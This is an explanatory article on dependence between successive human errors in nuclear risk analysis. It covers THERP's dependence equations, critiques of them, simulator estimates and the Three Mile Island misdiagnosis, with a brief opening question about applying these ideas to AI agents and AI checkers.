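# Dependence and recovery between successive actions: from nuclear operators to AI agents

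## What dependence and recovery mean in a risk model

Human reliability analysis is the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people make mistakes when running a hazardous system, and how much those mistakes add to the risk of an accident. It has been used mainly in nuclear power since the 1970s. One of its oldest difficulties is that mistakes tend to occur together, which analysts call dependence. A crew that gets one action wrong is often more likely to get the next one wrong, and a colleague who checks the work may miss what the crew missed. Recovery is catching and correcting an error before it does harm.

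Large language models, the AI systems that generate text and computer code, raise the same difficulty. A model that answers a question wrongly may repeat the error on a second attempt, and a model that checks another's work may overlook the same things. An agent, which is a model that carries out a long task one action at a time, may build on its own earlier mistake. It is an open question whether methods designed for control-room crews can usefully quantify these forms of dependence.

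### One accident sequence with two operator actions

*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) describes an incident at a pressurized-water reactor. The plant was shut down, and staff were preparing to remove the lid of the reactor vessel. A test on the main generator caused an electrical disturbance, which made a relief valve open and stay open, and cooling water began to drain into a holding tank. The water level in the reactor system fell by about 15 inches, or 2,000 gallons. The operators recognised the problem and closed off the leak within 17 minutes.

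The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, wanted to know how likely such an event was to end in core damage. Analysts estimate this with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines equipment failures and human failures into accident sequences with estimated frequencies. They usually draw the sequences as an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a system or a crew either succeeds or fails. The NRC's glossary of risk terms gives the example of a parachute jump. The first branch is whether the main chute opens. If it doesn't, the second is whether the reserve opens, and the jumper dies only if both fail.

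For the draining reactor, the path that contributed most to the estimated risk included two human failures. The operators first had to notice that they were losing coolant, before the level fell so low that they lost shutdown cooling. If they failed, they had 70 minutes to start pumping water into the reactor and prevent core damage. Each failure is a human failure event, which is a failed operator action as represented in the plant's risk model. The action usually consists of several smaller tasks.

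The human error probability (HEP) is the chance that a person or crew fails a defined task on one occasion. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, Kelly and Boring's (2009) training course for the NRC, puts ordinary performance at one failure in 100 to 1,000 attempts. Exceptionally good performance might reach one in 10,000 or even 100,000, and poor performance is one in ten or worse. By these figures, people are much less reliable than typical hardware. Kelly and Boring warn that pushing the estimates lower in regulatory work is tempting but unrealistic.

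A cutset is a set of failures that together cause the accident, but would not if any one of them were removed. If a plant loses its outside power supply and all its emergency diesel generators fail, the electric cooling pumps stop whether or not they are also broken, so a broken pump does not belong in that cutset. In the draining reactor, the leak, the missed diagnosis and the failure to inject water belong in the same cutset, because success at either human action would save the core.

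### Why multiplying can mislead

The analyst calculates a cutset's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its members. Suppose each of the two operator actions fails once in 100 tries. If the failures are independent, both happen together once in 10,000 tries, since 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the second failure always follows the first, both happen together once in 100 tries. Most real cases presumably fall between these two rates.

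| Chance that the second action fails, given that the first has failed | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (independent) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |
| Certain | 1 in 100 |

The left-hand column gives the conditional error probability, and the right-hand column gives the joint HEP, the probability that all the human failures in one cutset happen together. If such a leak occurred once in ten years, core damage would occur once in 100,000 years in the top row and once in 1,000 years in the bottom row. Someone who tallied each action separately could find the same failure rate of one in 100 in both cases, and would need a record of the two actions together to see the difference.

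Dependence means that the outcome of one action changes the probability that another fails. NRC staff distinguish the "individual" human error probability (HEP), which ignores what happened earlier, from the "dependent" HEP, which takes it into account. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) note in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* that other guidance calls the dependent HEP "adjusted" or "conditional". If the two values are equal, the actions are independent.

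In a worked example from Kelly and Boring's course, operators must isolate the reactor's coolant system from another system by closing either of two valves. The chance of failing to close the first valve is 0.01 and the chance of failing to close the second is 0.5, so the chance of leaving both open is 0.005. Two other ways to fail, each with a probability of 0.01, bring the total for the task to 0.025. If the chance of failing to close the second valve were also 0.01, independent of the first, the total would be 0.0201. The high figure for the second valve therefore accounts for about a fifth of the estimated risk. That figure is not a measured rate. The course gives no reason for it, and elsewhere uses 0.5 as a deliberately high placeholder for actions not yet analysed in detail.

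Dependence can also work in the crew's favour. A first failure might set off an alarm that makes the operators more careful with the next action. Analysts rarely model this. They mostly assume that "error begets error" (Boring, 2015, *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*) and adjust the probability of failure upwards. Kichline and colleagues point out that analysts also don't usually lower that probability after an earlier success. This is cautious, but the adjusted numbers leave out the ways an earlier action can help a later one.

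### A check is a second action

"Recovery" has two meanings in this field. In the NRC glossary, it means restoring a lost function by means other than repairing the broken part. In human reliability analysis, it usually means correcting an earlier failure, and Kelly and Boring list second checkers, alarms and automatic safety systems as possible ways to do this. Here, recovery means detecting and correcting an error before it has its consequence. The non-recovery probability is the chance that an error, once made, is not corrected in time.

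The arithmetic looks the same as for the two operator actions. If an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position once in 100 times, and a checker misses one wrong valve in ten, the valve stays wrong once in 1,000 times. The check has cut the risk tenfold.

But the one in ten has to be the checker's miss rate on valves that *this operator* got wrong, because the checker's failure can depend on the operator's. A checker might catch nine out of ten faults planted at random by an examiner and still miss nearly all of the operator's own errors, because the same misleading label confuses them both. The non-recovery probability would then be close to one, and the check would provide almost no protection.

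In *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA*, a paper about a database of operating events, Whaley, Boring and colleagues (2007) point out that a second checker who shares the operator's mindset is not truly independent. The later guidance by Whaley and Kelly describes how this might happen. The checker stands at the operator's shoulder, the two know and trust each other, and there is no form to fill in. An alarm is free of the operator's assumptions, but somebody still has to hear and believe it.

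In most pairs of human failure events in a cutset, the second action is not a check on the first. Whaley and Kelly could not think of a case in the NRC's plant models where it was. Injecting water into the draining reactor, for example, was another chance to save the core, not a check on the earlier diagnosis. But to take that chance, the crew would have had to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

### Two ways for errors to coincide

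Two actions have static causal dependence when they tend to fail together because they share a cause that existed before either. For example, a cook whose kitchen scale reads low weighs out too much flour, and later too much sugar. The scale was faulty before the cook started and caused both errors; the flour had no effect on the sugar.

In dynamic causal dependence, the first failure changes the conditions under which the second action is taken. For example, a driver who misses a motorway exit is now late, flustered and on an unfamiliar road, and misses the next turning as well. The second turning would have been easy if the driver had taken the first exit.

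The terms come from *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026). Its static example is two plant actions that rely on the same procedure. If the first fails for a reason related to using the procedure, the analyst has reason to suspect that the procedure is confusing or incomplete, and should expect more trouble with the second. The failure may change only what the analyst knows about the plant, not the plant itself. In the dynamic example, a crew fails to diagnose a fault, and the failure raises stress, workload or time pressure for the actions that follow.

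Cheng and colleagues also distinguish both cases from one in which actions merely occur in sequence. An action may be needed only because an earlier one failed, as the water injection was, and still be no harder because of that failure. Its conditional error probability is then the same as its ordinary HEP.

We cannot distinguish static from dynamic dependence by counting joint failures alone, but the two need different remedies. The cook needs another scale, because correcting the flour will not correct the sugar. The driver needs to get over the first mistake, perhaps by stopping for a minute to look at a map. A second cook who checks the ingredients on the same scale will confirm the wrong weight, even if calm and well rested.

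In the extreme case, a shared cause makes the second failure certain. *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) describes a method in which analysts set the probability of the second failure to 1.0 when both actions use the same procedure, the first action probably failed because of a defect in that procedure, and the crew has no opportunity to recover from the defect between the two actions.

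Not everyone accepts that a shared influence amounts to dependence. Whaley and colleagues hold that when several errors stem from the same poor working practices but are otherwise unrelated, the analyst should record a shared "performance shaping factor" rather than dependence. These factors are conditions that make errors more or less likely, such as stress, training or the quality of procedures. Whaley and Kelly give the practical reason that an analyst who raises both HEPs because of high stress, then corrects for dependence because of the same stress, has counted the stress twice.

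The objection holds only when the analyst knows whether the shared condition is present. An analyst who knows that the scale is faulty can raise both error probabilities and then multiply them. But if the scale only might be faulty, multiplying the two average error rates underestimates the chance of both errors, because both are more likely on days when it is faulty. Analysts who build a plant's basic risk model usually face this uncertainty. Whaley and Kelly concede that such models are unlikely to contain information on why the first action failed. Static causal dependence is therefore a real form of dependence, at least for any cause that the individual HEPs do not already take into account.

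### Small steps and whole events

The expected dependence also varies with the size of the actions. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and colleagues developed for the NRC in the early 1980s, deals with small steps inside a task, such as pressing buttons and turning switches. It grades the dependence between them in five levels, from zero to complete. At this scale dependence is the norm, and an analyst must justify treating two steps as independent.

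Later methods, including SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC uses, applied the same model between whole human failure events. Whaley and Kelly argue that SPAR-H users should presume such events are independent rather than dependent. Between one event and the next, time passes, alarms sound and other people arrive. Appearing in the same cutset is no reason to think two events are dependent. A wrong understanding of the situation can carry over, so the analyst needs to ask why the first action failed. If an operator understood the situation but reached for the wrong switch, the next action is no more likely to fail. If the operator misread the situation, later actions will probably go wrong too, until new information corrects the misreading.

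Boring suggests that the boundary between two human failure events might be defined as the point where dependence stops. On that view, applying THERP's model across the boundary departs from its original intent, although Boring does not claim that the resulting numbers are wrong. But analysts have no standard way of drawing the boundary. Some start from a plant system and group every action that affects it, while others start from a list of tasks and combine them into events. The same two actions could therefore be steps of one event in one model and separate events in another, and the analyst's starting presumption about dependence would differ accordingly.

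For the draining reactor, Whaley and Kelly set the dependence between the missed diagnosis and the failure to inject water at zero. If the level kept falling, the pumps that remove leftover heat would start to cavitate (vapour bubbles would form in the water passing through them) and alarms would go off. Whaley and Kelly consider this enough to force the operators to recognise the leak. That judgement is reasonable, but the scenario supposes a crew that may already have disbelieved its level readings, and they also warn that information does not break dependence if operators explain it away. The real crew found the leak in time, so the incident did not test the judgement. With the illustrative figures above, if one such crew in ten explained away the alarms and failed to act, the joint HEP would be at least ten times the independent value.

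## THERP's five levels of dependence

An analyst who doubts that two actions are independent needs a conditional error probability between the second action's ordinary HEP and 1. The analyst could calculate it from records of how often the second action fails after the first has failed, but such records rarely exist. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, offered a model for use when they are missing. They advised analysts to use real data where they had any, and otherwise to choose between the model and their own direct estimate. The 1980 text was a draft, and Minogue, in *Research Information Letter No. 140*, dates the final edition to August 1983. Analysts still use the dependence equations from the final edition.

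THERP's five levels are zero, low, moderate, high and complete dependence. The analyst picks a level, and an equation turns it into a probability.

### The five equations

The basic HEP of the second action, k, is its chance of failure considered in isolation. The table gives the chance that the second action fails given that the first has failed, and includes a worked example for two actions that each have a HEP of 0.01.

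| Level | Equation | Second fails, given that the first has failed | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0199 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.0595 | 1 in 1,681 | 0.0194 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.151 | 1 in 660 | 0.0185 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.505 | 1 in 198 | 0.0150 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.0100 |

All five equations have the form a + (1 − a)k, where k is the second action's usual failure probability and a is the degree of dependence, which equals 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1 at the five levels. After a first failure, the second action can be pictured as failing automatically with probability a and otherwise failing at its usual rate. At the low level with k = 0.01, its failure probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595.

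THERP has matching equations for when the first action succeeds. If the second action's basic chance of success is s = 1 − k, its chance of success after an earlier success is s at zero dependence, (1 + 19s)/20 at low, (1 + 6s)/7 at moderate, (1 + s)/2 at high and 1 at complete dependence. With high dependence and k = 0.01, the chance of success is 0.995, so the chance of an error falls from 0.01 to 0.005.

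The last two columns of the table move in opposite directions because dependence makes errors cluster, so both joint failures and error-free runs become more common. Dependence therefore makes failure less likely when a plant needs both actions to succeed, but more likely when it needs only one of them, as in most accident sequences.

For longer sequences, Swain and Guttmann treat each task as dependent only on the one immediately before it. In their example, three tasks have HEPs of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, with low dependence between the first two and high dependence between the last two. The chance of failing all three is 0.001 × 0.05285 × 0.5025, or about one in 38,000. If the tasks were independent, it would be about one in 67 million, which Swain and Guttmann consider unbelievable for most human activities. They concede that ignoring the earlier tasks is "not entirely valid", but think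 the underlying error rates are too uncertain to justify a more detailed model.

### How an analyst picks a level

Swain and Guttmann say there are no set rules for choosing a level of dependence, but they give guidelines. Dependence rises when two actions are close together in space and time, when they serve the same function, and when the people involved have similar status, training and responsibilities. An analyst unsure between two levels should take the higher one, which gives a more cautious estimate of joint failure but a more optimistic estimate of complete success. If the joint HEP is still suspiciously low, the analyst should reconsider the level.

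Preparing a tax return illustrates most of the scale. A firm that fills in the form from a client's records cannot spot a plausible but wrong expense, so its work depends completely on the client's. If someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it up again in the same way, the dependence is high. Adding from the bottom upwards the second time reduces it to low but not to zero, because a badly written 3 that looked like an 8 the first time will probably look like an 8 again. If they wait a day, the second addition is practically independent of the first. But someone who misread an ambiguous instruction is likely to misread it the same way a day later, and Swain and Guttmann assign this case high or complete dependence.

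The same two actions can also need different levels of dependence for different kinds of error. Operators often reach for a pair of switches together, so an operator who forgets one will forget the other, and dependence is complete for omissions. Dependence may be lower for turning a switch the wrong way. If one switch turns clockwise and the other anticlockwise, an operator who gets one wrong may well get the other right.

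The guidelines leave much to the analyst's judgment. Swain and Guttmann regret that they cannot offer detailed rules for judging functional relatedness, which depends on what the operator perceives as belonging together. Whaley and colleagues warn against applying the criteria too rigidly. One crew can work on unrelated tasks in the same room at the same time, and different people acting far apart in time can share a mistaken belief. THERP has separate tables for control-room crews and for people who check others' work.

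The dependence level is also one of the last things the analyst applies. In Bell and Swain's (1983) companion guide, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, the analyst looks up a nominal HEP, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and then corrects for dependence. So k already includes the conditions the analyst knows about. Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of the handbook's HEPs are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants.

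### One person repeating a task

In one of the handbook's examples, a technician calibrates three setpoints, the readings at which instruments trigger a safety action. The technician first sets up test equipment, and gets this wrong once in 100 times. A faulty setup makes the first setpoint look wrong, so the technician changes it to an incorrect value. When the second setpoint also seems to need correcting, nine technicians in ten become suspicious, recheck the equipment and find the mistake. The tenth carries on and miscalibrates all three setpoints.

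The chance of miscalibrating all three is 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or one in 1,000. If the three errors were independent, each with a probability of 0.01, the chance would be one in a million.

Swain and Guttmann then refine the example by supposing that half of the faulty setups call for a small adjustment, which looks normal, and half for a large one. When the adjustment is large, only one technician in ten accepts the first change, and one in 100 of those accepts the second. The total chance of three bad setpoints falls to about one in 2,000, nearly all of it from the small errors.

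They estimated a probability of 0.1 for the second setpoint directly, because they had more confidence in that than in an estimate from the five levels. A single level for "repeated calibration" would also hide how dependence changes along the sequence. The first bad calibration follows automatically from the setup. The technician has a real chance to notice the problem at the second, but not after that.

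Errors of this kind can dominate a plant's risk. Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, describe an operator who tests three pumps in the backup feedwater system and leaves the discharge valves closed each time. This error and repeated miscalibration were among the most important human errors in a federal study of reactor accidents. Samanta and Mitra point out that a mistake on one pump can carry over only to the pumps tested after it. With hardware failures, by contrast, any component can cause any other to fail.

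Repetition can also make a person less likely to notice a fault. Swain and Guttmann put a daily inspector's chance of noticing a misplaced valve at 10% on the first day, 5% on the second, 2.5% on the third, 1% on the fourth and 0.1% a day after that, because the inspector comes to see the wrong position as normal. One inspector making 30 daily rounds would find the valve about 20% of the time, while 30 different inspectors making one round each would find it 96% of the time. These figures combine a laboratory curve for recognising words with Swain and Guttmann's guesses about plants, so the contrast is more credible than the exact percentages.

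### Why the second error rate hardly matters

When k is small, the term (1 − a)k almost vanishes, and the conditional error probability settles close to a.

| Basic HEP of the second action, k | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.229 | 0.550 |
| 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.151 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.144 | 0.501 |
| 0.0001 | 0.050 | 0.143 | 0.500 |

Suppose a plant retrains its staff and cuts the second action's HEP from 0.01 to 0.001. If the actions were independent, the joint HEP would fall tenfold. At low dependence it falls by 14%, and at high dependence by less than 1%, so the plant gets little credit for the training unless the analyst also changes the dependence level. Cutting the first action's HEP tenfold would still cut the joint HEP tenfold.

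Swain and Guttmann wanted this behaviour because they distrusted very low HEPs, and their equations stop an analyst from multiplying two of them into an even less credible number. They had considered placing the three middle levels at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way from k to 1. For two actions with HEPs of 0.01, however, moving from zero to low dependence would then have raised the joint HEP from one in 10,000 to one in 400, which seemed too large. A logarithmic scale gave joint HEPs that seemed too low. They settled on roughly 5%, 15% and 50% as "interim values", based on their judgement of which joint HEPs looked believable rather than on counts of paired errors.

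In an appendix to the handbook, the statistician R. G. Easterling suggests another reasonable formula, in which a first failure multiplies the *odds* of a second, say by 100. An HEP of 0.01 then becomes 0.50, the same as at THERP's high level. But an HEP of 0.001 becomes only 0.09, whereas THERP still gives 0.50. A multiplier below 1 could represent an error that makes the next one less likely. The insensitivity to k therefore comes from THERP's equations and may not reflect how people behave.

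### The degree of dependence as a correlation

Error correlation is the statistical correlation between two yes-or-no indicators of error. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. For two actions with the same error rate, it equals a.

To see why, let both actions fail with overall probability k. The chance that both fail is k[a + (1 − a)k]. The covariance of the two indicators is this joint probability minus the value under independence, k²:

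k[a + (1 − a)k] − k² = ak(1 − k)

The variance of each indicator is k(1 − k). Dividing the covariance by the variance leaves a.

We can place a measured correlation directly on THERP's scale, where 0.05 is low dependence, 0.14 is moderate and 0.5 is high. When errors are common, the correlation is a better guide than the raw conditional probability. If two judges are each wrong 30% of the time, independently, the second is wrong in 30% of the cases where the first is wrong. Comparing that 0.30 with the nuclear figures would wrongly put their dependence between moderate and high. If their errors were highly dependent, with a correlation of 0.5, the conditional probability would be 0.65.

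Unequal error rates need a correction. Let p be the first action's overall error rate, q the second's, and r the correlation between them. The covariance is now ap(1 − q), and dividing by the two standard deviations gives:

r = a × √[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

or, solving for the degree of dependence:

a = r × √[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]

Unlike the correlation, a depends on which judge's errors we start from. Suppose one judge is wrong 30% of the time, another is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. If we start from the worse judge's errors, the better judge repeats 28% of them, and a is 0.20. If we start from the better judge's errors, the worse judge repeats 85% of them, and a is 0.79. Converting a correlation into a THERP level therefore requires specifying whose error comes first.

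Easterling's appendix also helps to show what kind of shared cause would produce a given level of dependence. It calculates the joint probability within each shared condition, such as a particular operator or plant, and then averages over the conditions. Suppose the two errors are independent once the condition is fixed. If a technician's HEP is 0.001 on half of all days and 0.019 on the other half, the average is 0.01 and a is only 0.008, well below the level for low dependence. If the HEP is 0.5 on 2% of days and zero on the rest, the average is still 0.01 but a is 0.49. Ordinary variation between days therefore adds little dependence. For a shared cause to produce high dependence, it has to be something rare that makes an error very likely, such as a badly set up instrument.

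### When the second error is rarer than the first

Two errors can't happen together more often than either happens at all. If the first action fails with probability p and the second with overall probability q, the conditional error probability therefore cannot exceed q/p. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, object that THERP ignores this limit. In their example the first event has a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.04, so the conditional probability can be at most 0.057. THERP gives 0.088 at the low level and 1 at the complete level. (Herberger and Boring actually compare THERP's joint probabilities with the limits on conditional ones, but the conflict remains when we compare like with like.)

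The problem also arises with HEPs more typical of operator actions than 70%. Swain and Guttmann give an example in which the first HEP is 0.01, the second is 0.001 and dependence is high. The joint HEP is 0.005, five times the HEP for the second error alone. The conditional probability can be at most 0.1, so a can be at most about 0.099. Only the zero and low levels of dependence meet this limit.

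Whether this is a contradiction depends on what k means. Swain and Guttmann define k, the basic HEP, as the error rate of a task in isolation. An operator may almost never forget a switch when it is the only one to operate, yet always forget it after forgetting its partner. If we apply both the failure and the success equations, the second action's overall error rate becomes ap + (1 − a)k. In the handbook's example that is 0.0055, which is above the joint HEP of 0.005, so there is no contradiction. A contradiction can arise when an analyst takes k from records of the second action in normal use, because those records already include the occasions when it followed a failure. That figure is q, so the limit of q/p applies.

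Herberger and Boring also prove that THERP's equations agree with Bayes' rule only when the two error rates are equal. Their proof applies the equation once in each direction and compares the joint probabilities. I think this objection is weaker, because the handbook's equation describes the effect of an earlier action on a later one, and that influence need not be the same in reverse, as with Samanta and Mitra's pumps.

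They also object that THERP leaves out negative dependence, where one error makes the next less likely. Swain and Guttmann knew of such cases, but thought them rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a nuclear plant. The omission matters little when errors are rare. If two actions each have an HEP of 0.01, their joint HEP is one in 10,000 under independence. Perfect negative dependence would lower it to zero, while perfect positive dependence would raise it to one in 100. The omission matters much more when errors are common. Two actions that each fail half the time could fail together anywhere from never to half the time.

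Herberger and Boring propose a scale that runs from independence to the highest conditional probability that probability theory allows. Their high, intermediate and low levels lie a half, a quarter and an eighth of the way up. For the handbook's pair of 0.01 and 0.001, high dependence would give a conditional probability of about 0.05 instead of 0.50. This value stays within the limit, but the new fractions are no better supported by data than the old ones.

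### Estimating the levels from a simulator

Four decades after the handbook, Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, tried to measure a. They used records of student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power, because professionals made too few errors on the simplified simulator. For each pair of actions, they counted the trials in which the first action failed, w, and the trials in which both failed, m. The ratio m/w estimates the conditional error probability. Setting it equal to a + (1 − a)k and solving gives:

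a = (m − wk) / [w(1 − k)]

They treat a negative result as zero. The table lists their eight pairs by procedure step. The third column gives approximate counts derived from the reported failure rates.

| Pair of steps | Trials | First action failed | Both failed | Estimated a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 8.4 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 53% |
| 4.1 and 9.2 | 12 | 3 or 4 | 1 | 33% |
| 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
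| 5.2 and 6.3.1 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 53% |
| 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 6.3.2 and 8.3 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 8.4 and 8.7.1 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 8.4 and 9.2 | 12 | 4 or 5 | 1 | 25% |

Most of the estimates range from high to complete dependence, and a few fall between moderate and high. But each is based on between one and five failures of the first action. If the second action also failed in one of two such cases, the 95% confidence interval for the conditional probability is 1% to 99%, and for one in five it is 1% to 72%. The two values of 53% should probably be 50%, because they appear to combine a failure rate from 16 trials with a joint failure rate from 15.

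The table also includes only pairs that failed together at least once. It therefore excludes any pair in which the first action failed and the second never did, which would have given an estimate of zero. No included pair had more than five first failures, so the smallest possible ratio was one in five, which is also the smallest in the table. THERP's low and moderate levels are below that and could not have appeared.

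The value of k may be an even bigger problem. Yang and Park argue that earlier actions had already affected every action in the experiment, so they could not get a dependence-free HEP from the data and borrowed 0.001 from SPAR-H instead. Yet the students failed step 8.4 in about a third of trials and step 4.1, the earliest on the list, in a quarter. Assuming a k of 0.001 therefore means attributing nearly all of the students' ordinary unreliability to dependence. If their basic HEP for step 8.4 was really a third, the estimate for the first pair drops from 53% to about 25%. Independent errors at these rates would produce two or more joint failures in 15 trials more than a third of the time.

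Steps 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 are better evidence of dependence. Both failed in the same two trials and no others. If the errors were independent, the chance of this would be about one in 105. The steps are adjacent in the procedure and use the same area of the display, so the handbook's guidelines would predict strong dependence. However, a coincidence like this is weaker evidence when it is found by searching through many possible pairs.

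Yang and Park then tested whether six features of a pair predicted a, each recording whether the two actions were the same or different in some respect. Estimated dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the actions used different areas of the display, 40 points lower for different types of task and 22 points lower for different types of error. It was 28 points higher when the actions required different kinds of thinking, and Yang and Park suggest this may be because a diagnosis followed by an execution is one continuous task. Whether the actions shared a procedure page or a type of component made no significant difference.

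The result for display areas agrees with the handbook's advice about closeness in space. But the six features together explained only 37% of the variation, and the results are subject to the uncertainty in the estimates of a. The reported significance levels imply that the analysis used several dozen pairs, many more than the eight in the table, but pairs that share a step or a student are not independent observations. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary and are collecting more data.

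With k = 0.01, telling low dependence from moderate would take about 70 failures of the first action, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. If the first action fails once in 100 attempts, that means about 7,000 trials for a single pair of actions.

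## Three Mile Island: a misdiagnosis that a whole crew shared

Simulator records are still too sparse to measure how much one operator error raises the chance of the next. An accident can't give us that number either, but an inquiry can reconstruct what each person saw and believed, and so show why one failure followed another. On 28 March 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania because cooling water leaked through an open valve. The crew could have stopped the leak from the control room at any time, but they believed the valve was closed.

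### The sequence of actions

President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, which took testimony from the crew and reported in October 1979. It found that the accident began at about 4 a.m., when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The reactor shut itself down and the pressure fell. The valve should have closed again after about ten seconds, but it stuck open.

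The relief valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water with steam above it that controls the pressure in the cooling system. Operators could close a second valve on the same pipe, the block valve, if the relief valve failed. But when a light on the control panel went out, they took this to mean that the relief valve had closed. The light going out showed only that the valve had lost the electric power that held it open, not that it had actually closed.

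Two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically started the emergency pumps that inject water into the reactor. The crew had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself, and they took the high, rising level in the pressurizer to mean that the system held too much water. But water was escaping through the top of the pressurizer, and as the pressure dropped, steam formed elsewhere in the system and pushed more water up into the pressurizer.

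The operators' training had stressed that they must not let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. So they turned off one injection pump and cut the flow from the other.

| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The relief valve fails to close |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts automatically |
| 4½ minutes | Operators stop one injection pump and throttle the other |
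| 8 minutes | An operator finds that closed valves are blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators, and opens them |
| 15 minutes | The tank that collects water from the relief valve bursts its safety disc and spills into the reactor building |
| 73 and 100 minutes | Operators turn off the main coolant pumps, two at a time, because they are vibrating |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The crew closes the block valve |
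| Over 3 hours | The crew restores full injection |

The commission concluded that the event would have been minor if the crew had closed the block valve early or left the injection pumps running. Two human failures had to occur together for the core to be damaged, as with the draining reactor that Whaley and Kelly describe.

Missing the open valve was an error of omission, a failure to do something that was needed. Throttling the injection was an error of commission, a deliberate action that made things worse. In *Multidisciplinary Framework for Human Reliability Analysis*, Barriere, Wreathall and colleagues (1995) complained that plant risk models still covered mainly errors of omission, although errors of commission had played a part in several serious events, including this one. They thought the most important commissions to model were those that lead to further, dependent errors. A model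 that included only the operators' failure to *start* injection would have left out what happened at Three Mile Island, where the pumps started automatically.

### How the crew explained away the evidence

The plant's procedures treated a temperature above 200°F in the pipe downstream of the relief valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the valve, or one near it, had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the crew were used to high readings. The shift supervisor also reasoned that the valve had opened briefly, as it should, and that the pipe would take time to cool. Both explanations were plausible, so the reading did little to warn the crew that the valve was open.

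The gauges for the collecting tank were on a panel behind the main console. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, many of them unimportant. Later, detectors outside the core counted more neutrons, because steam blocks neutrons less well than water does, and some of the staff feared that the reactor was starting up again. The main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water, so the operators turned them off to protect them. That was a sensible way to treat a vibrating pump, but it ended the forced flow that had been keeping the core cool.

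Whaley and Kelly explain this sort of persistence with the data/frame theory of Gary Klein and colleagues. A frame is a person's working explanation of a situation, even a sketchy one. It determines which data seem relevant and what they appear to mean. When something doesn't fit, the person can question either the frame or the data. At Three Mile Island, the frame was roughly that the valve was closed and there was too much water. The crew could attribute a hot pipe to residual heat, and the high water level confirmed the frame. An error persists as long as people can fit new data into the frame or dismiss them.

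The theory also describes competent work. Whaley and Kelly point to research on experienced decision-makers, who match a situation to a familiar pattern, which brings a suitable response to mind. This is fast and usually right. If they match the wrong pattern, they reach the wrong response just as quickly, and they can discover the mistake only through feedback.

Psychologists call the failure to revise an outdated assessment fixation. *Behind Human Error* (1994), by David Woods and colleagues, uses the term only when the behaviour persists over time and there were cues that could have prompted a revision. Someone who never had the relevant information, or lacked the knowledge to interpret it, is not fixated. In fixation, the first assessment is often reasonable given what was known at the time, but becomes an error when the person doesn't revise it as the situation changes.

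*Behind Human Error* summarises three patterns that Véronique De Keyser and Woods described in 1990. In "everything but that", people try one explanation after another without considering the right one, so their behaviour looks incoherent. In "this and nothing else", they stick to one strategy and may repeat an action or recheck an instrument several times without making progress. In "everything is O.K.", they discount signs that something is wrong.

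Three Mile Island does not fit just one of these patterns. The crew treated the hot pipe as normal, which resembles the third pattern, and they kept relying on the pressurizer level, which resembles the second. But they knew something was wrong, and they considered a restarting reactor and a leaking steam generator before anyone acted on the relief valve, which is closer to "everything but that".

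It is easy to judge the operators unfairly in hindsight. *Behind Human Error* points out that some discrepant signals really are false alarms, which a good diagnostician has to ignore. Someone who reconsiders everything at each new signal may never form a coherent picture. In what researchers call garden-path problems, strong early cues point to a plausible wrong answer, and the later cues that favour the right one are weaker. Reasoning that works on most problems will fail on these. The accident looks like a problem of this type, because the dark panel light and the rising water level were strong early cues. Better-motivated operators would probably have made the same mistake.

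### Why one belief made several actions fail

Once the operators believed that the system was too full, their training required them to throttle the injection. The conditional error probability for that action was therefore close to 1, whatever their usual rate of mistakes in handling pumps. Whaley and Kelly quote human reliability analyst Anthony Spurgin's criterion for spotting such cases in advance. Two actions are "cognitively connected" if their diagnosis depends on the same plant indications, or if a procedure couples them. A wrong diagnosis is then likely to spoil all the actions that follow from it.

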